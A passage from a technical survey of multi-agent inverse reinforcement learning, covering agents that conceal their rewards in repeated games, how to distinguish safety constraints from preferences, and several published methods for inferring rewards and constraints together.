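Mao and colleagues treat the first row as an upper bound, but two weaker methods exceed it in the particle game. An adversary whose reward is inferred wrongly can be a weaker opponent, and the method that ignores mutual influence left the adversary with less reward, −22.19 instead of −18.91. A high score for the learner is therefore poor evidence of accurate inference when interests conflict. It is better evidence that the bi-level method's results are close to the first row in both environments.

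### Opponents who hide their rewards

The expert in Mao and colleagues' method acts on its true reward and does not try to mislead the learner. An opponent may have good reason to mislead, because an agent with predictable behaviour can lose everything it would gain from private information. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a 2018 proof by Braverman and colleagues that a seller can extract a buyer's full surplus if the seller knows that the buyer uses a mean-based learning algorithm. Such an algorithm almost always chooses among the actions that have done best on average so far.

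Suppose an item is worth 2 or 3 to the buyer in each round, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. The seller's best fixed price is 2, which leaves the buyer an average gain of 0.5. By changing the price over time to exploit the buyer's learning algorithm, the seller can raise its average revenue from 2 to almost 2.5, leaving the buyer almost no gain.

A repeated game between an intruder and a guard shows how much an agent can gain by hiding its reward. The intruder wants something from either the vault or the office, with equal probability, and the guard does not know which. Each night, the intruder enters one room and the guard protects one. The intruder earns 1 if it enters the room it wants and the guard is in the other room, and 0 otherwise. The guard loses what the intruder earns. Afterwards, the guard learns which room the intruder entered, but not whether it was the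 one it wanted.

If the intruder always enters the room it wants, it succeeds on the first night with probability 1/2. The guard then knows the intruder's target and protects that room from then on, so the intruder expects to earn 0.5 in total, however long the game lasts. If the intruder instead tosses a coin every night to choose a room, it enters the right one half the time, and the guard learns nothing. The intruder then earns an average of 1/4 per night whatever the guard does, or 25 over 100 nights. On the last night it has no reason left to hide its target and can go straight there, which raises the expected total to 25.25.

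Aumann and Maschler's theorem from the 1960s shows that the intruder cannot do better in the long run against the best possible guard. Let p be the probability the guard assigns to the vault being the target, and u(p) what the intruder can guarantee per night if its behaviour does not depend on its target. The intruder's best long-run average is the value at p of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. In this game u(p) = p(1 − p), which is already concave, so revealing information never helps in the long run. In games where u is not concave, the informed player can gain by revealing some or all of what it knows.

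An observer who applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to the coin-tossing intruder would wrongly conclude that it values both rooms equally, and more nights of data would only make the observer more confident.

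## Telling a constraint from a preference

A safety constraint can hide an agent's reward even when the agent isn't trying to hide it, as the intruder in the previous section was. An agent that avoids an outcome may dislike it or may have to obey a rule against it. Games make preferences and constraints harder to tell apart, since under a coupled constraint an agent may hold back only because of its current partner.

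### What the two robots seem to want

This calculation continues the two-robot example and is not from a published study. With the limit pq ≤ 1/2, the robots' best independent policies are p = q = 0.707. Suppose an observer sees these policies and knows that the robots earn 3 if both take the detour and 2 if they choose differently, but does not know about the limit. The observer wants to infer x, the reward if both take the corridor.

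Without a limit, a robot randomises only if both actions are worth the same to it. Against a partner who enters the corridor with probability 0.707, this requires

0.293 × 2 + 0.707x = 0.293 × 3 + 0.707 × 2,

so x = 1 + 1/0.707 = 2.41. The true reward is 4. The difference of 1.59 is the penalty per unit of cost that would make a robot with the true reward indifferent, so the observer has inferred the reward minus the price of the limit.

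This mistake matters once circumstances change. If the building's owner widens the corridor and lifts the limit, a machine that follows the inferred reward chooses the detour, which earns 3, over the corridor, which it values at 2.41 but whose true reward is 4. The mistake can also be dangerous if the limit stays but meeting in the corridor becomes worth 1 more. The corridor's inferred reward then rises to 3.41, so the machine sends both robots into the corridor every time, at twice the limit.

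An attentive observer could notice that something is wrong with the inferred game. The robots earn only 2.29 in it by mixing, although they could earn 3 by always taking the detour. Gradient learners would also leave this mixed equilibrium after the slightest disturbance.

The other equilibria on the curve pq = 1/2 show the limit more clearly. At (1, 1/2), the second robot's indifference implies that x = 2, while the first robot's preference for the corridor implies that x is at least 3. No shared reward satisfies both conditions, but the contradiction disappears if the observer allows the robots to have different rewards.

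### Learning rewards and constraints together

One response is to infer both at once. Liu and Zhu, in *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (2022), developed a method for several cooperating experts whose recordings belong to different learners. The learners cannot share the recordings, for example for privacy reasons. They know the transition probabilities and know that the experts never incur any cost. They also choose the features from which they build the reward and cost functions as weighted sums. The method works on two levels:

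1. At the outer level, each learner has an estimate of the cost weights, which determine the forbidden combinations of states and actions.
2. At the inner level, the learners find reward weights and a price on cost for these constraints. The resulting policy is as random as possible while matching the average reward features and expected cost in the recordings.
3. The learners adjust the cost weights to make the recorded actions more likely under this policy, and return to step 2.

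The learners exchange estimates and gradients throughout, instead of recordings. Liu and Zhu proved that the learners' estimates converge to common values, close to a point where small changes to the cost weights bring almost no improvement. This does not guarantee that the learners find the true constraints. The remaining error after K inner steps is of order 1/√(log K), so halving this bound from its value at 1,000 steps takes a trillion steps.

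In the main experiment, three experts crossed a nine-by-nine grid without hitting obstacles or one another. Four learners received 10, 20, 30 and 40 recordings. The table compares them with a single learner and two greedy methods, each of which had all 100 recordings. The greedy methods also knew the true rewards.

| Method | Total reward | True constraints missed | Learned constraints that were false | Violation rate |
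|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2,003 | – | – | 0% |
| Four distributed learners | 1,873 to 1,891 | 18% | 0% | 1.0% to 2.0% |
| One learner with all data | 1,885 | 18% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Greedy, causal entropy | 1,777 | 12% | 9% | 5.7% |
| Greedy, original version | 1,162 | 24% | 18% | 1.0% |

The distributed learners did about as well as the single learner. They missed some constraints because the experts would rarely have taken the forbidden actions anyway. In a second test, people steered two simulated drones to opposite doors, and two learners shared nine pairs of recorded flights. Drones following the learned policies reached the doors without colliding in 97% of runs, compared with 84% for the greedy method.

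However, good imitation did not mean that the learners had found the true rewards. In the grid, the distance between the learned and true reward weights was about 75% of the length of the true weight vector. Some of this distance may be a difference in scale, since weights with the right proportions but a quarter of the true size would give the same figure.

The features also helped separate rewards from constraints. The reward features in the grid described distance, so the learners could not directly represent a dislike of one particular square. If the reward and constraint functions could use the same features, it might not be possible to tell from the recordings alone which function explains an avoided square. The assumption of zero cost excludes limits on averages, such as pq ≤ 1/2.

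*Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (2023) presents a later method for recordings that arrive one after another. Its bounds on average regret and average constraint violation both fall as the number of recordings N grows, but more slowly than 1/√N.

### Constraints from equilibrium conditions

An observer who knows each agent's objective can infer the constraints from the agents' equilibrium behaviour. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) starts from recordings of a local Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by a small permitted change to its own path. The observer also knows the general form of the constraint, such as a minimum distance, but not its parameters.

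At such an equilibrium, every agent must satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard conditions for an optimum under constraints. The constraints must balance any incentive the agent has to change its path, and a constraint can contribute to that balance only if the agent is exactly at that constraint's limit.

For example, suppose two vehicles travel side by side and each driver wants to minimise x², the vehicle's squared distance from the middle of the road. The observer sees the vehicles at 0.5 and −0.5 metres. For the first vehicle, x² would fall at a rate of 2 × 0.5 = 1 if it moved inwards, so something must be stopping it. If the only possible reason is a minimum distance between the vehicles, that distance must be 1 metre. If the drivers had preferred their current positions, the observer could conclude only that the minimum is at most 1 metre.

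The algorithm searches for constraint parameters that satisfy the KKT conditions for all agents and recordings. For collision zones with flat sides, this becomes a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Several sets of parameters may fit, so Zhang and colleagues call a plan safe only if it meets the constraints under every set, and unsafe only if it breaks them under every set. Since the true parameters are always among those that fit, both labels are correct, but some plans receive neither.

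In simulations with two agents, the method recovered the true parameters of several kinds of collision limit. Its estimates were less accurate with imperfect recordings from small ground robots, but cautious planning still produced safe paths. Plans based on a single best guess of the constraint were unsafe in a simulated case where the recordings did not fully determine it. A single-agent version of the method failed to recover the constraints. A method that represented the limits in the agents' cost functions, rather than as constraints, led to unsafe plans.

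*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies the reverse problem, where the observer knows the shared constraint but not the agents' costs. The agents move according to linear equations with random noise and have quadratic costs, and the constraint is a linear limit on their average positions. Every constrained equilibrium of this kind is also an ordinary equilibrium of an unconstrained game in which each agent's cost has an extra linear term that accounts for the constraint. The robots' inferred reward of 2.41 arises in the same way.

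Separating this price from the agents' own costs can show whether a car turned sharply because it wanted to or because it had to avoid another car. In the two-vehicle example, suppose the observer knows that the minimum distance is 1 metre but not which line each vehicle prefers. If λ is the price of the limit, the first vehicle's preferred line is at

0.5 − λ/2 metres.

A constraint multiplier of 0 means that the vehicle already has the position it prefers, and a multiplier of 1 means that it would prefer the middle. Both values explain its current position, but only a multiplier of 1 predicts that it will move to the middle once the other vehicle leaves.

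Ren and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the conditions for costs and prices may have several solutions, and their algorithm selects one. In tests on 100 random games with three players and 20 time steps, the costs it found closely reproduced the players' policies and paths. But all the players wanted to be near the same point, so the experiment does not show that the algorithm can tell different preferred positions from the effect of a constraint. For games without constraints, they also bound the loss from using slightly wrong costs in a slightly different environment. They could not extend this bound to constrained games, partly because the price may not be unique.

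An observer can avoid the ambiguity if it knows what the agent would have done without the constraint. In *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), robots carry furniture together and share a goal, but only some know where the obstacles are. Each robot plans an action, and a safety filter changes it only as much as needed to satisfy a barrier condition like those described earlier. The other robots know the planned action, so they can attribute the change to an obstacle.

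The direction of the change shows where the obstacle lies, and the barrier condition gives its distance. Suppose that a robot's filter must keep at least half of the current safety margin at every step, where the margin is the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus 1. The robot planned to advance 1.5 metres but advances only 1 metre. If the centre is t metres beyond its new position, then

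t² − 1 = ½[(t + 1)² − 1],

so t = 2.73 metres. For round obstacles of known size, one observation is enough, provided that the filter actually changed the action and the robot can steer in every relevant direction.

This becomes harder when the robots must also stay in formation, because a robot may swerve to avoid an obstacle or to keep the right distance from a partner. When both limits are active in two dimensions, there are three equations for four unknowns. Nguyen and colleagues first check whether the formation alone explains the swerve. They then choose a solution close to the one they would get if the obstacle were the only cause.

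### Varying partners, tasks and limits

When the observer cannot see the agents' plans, how they respond to changes in their circumstances can provide the missing evidence. The table continues the calculation for the two robots, comparing robots that have the true reward and obey the limit with robots that have the inferred reward of 2.41 and no limit. In the first two rows, the partner's behaviour is fixed. In the other rows, both robots adjust and still behave alike, and the robots without the limit still randomise.

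| Change | Enters the corridor if limited | Enters the corridor if it dislikes meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Partner enters 60% of the time | 83% | 0% |
| Partner enters 90% of the time | 56% | 100% |
| Both taking the detour earns 2.5 instead of 3 | 71% | 55% |
| Limit rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 77% | 71% |

Any one of these changes separates the two explanations. Changing the partners is the most informative, because a limited robot enters less often as its partner enters more often, while the unlimited robot enters more often. Mao and colleagues' interactive learner already varies its own behaviour, but it infers only rewards, so it would have to represent a limit as a preference.

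An observer who does not know any of the payoffs needs to see the robot with a wider range of partners. The frequencies of 83% and 56% also fit a robot without a limit that likes an empty corridor, slightly dislikes a shared one and sometimes makes mistakes. With a partner who enters 71% of the time, this quantal response model predicts that the robot enters 75% of the time, close to the limited robot's 71%. A partner who enters only 20% of the time lets the observer tell the two robots apart, because the limited robot then always takes the detour, while the model predicts that the robot without a limit enters 97% of the time.

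Different tasks help because they show which attractive options an agent passes up. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes a method by Kim and colleagues (2023) that alternates between training a policy for each task under the current constraint and looking for a new constraint that best separates these policies from the experts' behaviour, on average over all tasks. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), Zhang, Chou and Chiu consider a single agent with a known reward. They use a learned model of the environment to generate better-rewarded alternatives close to the recorded behaviour, and treat these as evidence of what the constraint forbids, so nobody has to carry out an unsafe action.

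With several agents, an observer who reasons this way can mistake a failure to coordinate for a prohibition. Suppose the robots have no limit but are stuck on the detour, where they earn 3. An observer who treats the team as one agent sees that they could earn 4 in the corridor and concludes that they are not allowed to meet there. But they stay on the detour because neither robot can gain by entering the corridor alone. The observer should therefore vary one agent's behaviour at a time, as in the KKT conditions for each agent.

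*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns shared constraints and individual preferences from experts with different goals. If people with very different goals all avoid the same place, a common rule is a plausible explanation, but a shared dislike would lead to the same behavior.

Some ambiguities remain no matter how much data the observer collects. Zhang and colleagues proved that recordings cannot determine a limit that the other constraints make redundant. If a formation rule keeps two robots at least 1 metre apart, collision limits of 0.5 and 0.8 metres lead to the same behaviour. A strict ban is also hard to distinguish from a very strong dislike. An agent that loses 100 whenever it meets another agent will accept a 1% risk of meeting only for a gain of more than 1, while an agent under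 a strict ban will not accept the risk for any gain. If no recorded situation offers a gain that large, both agents behave the same way.
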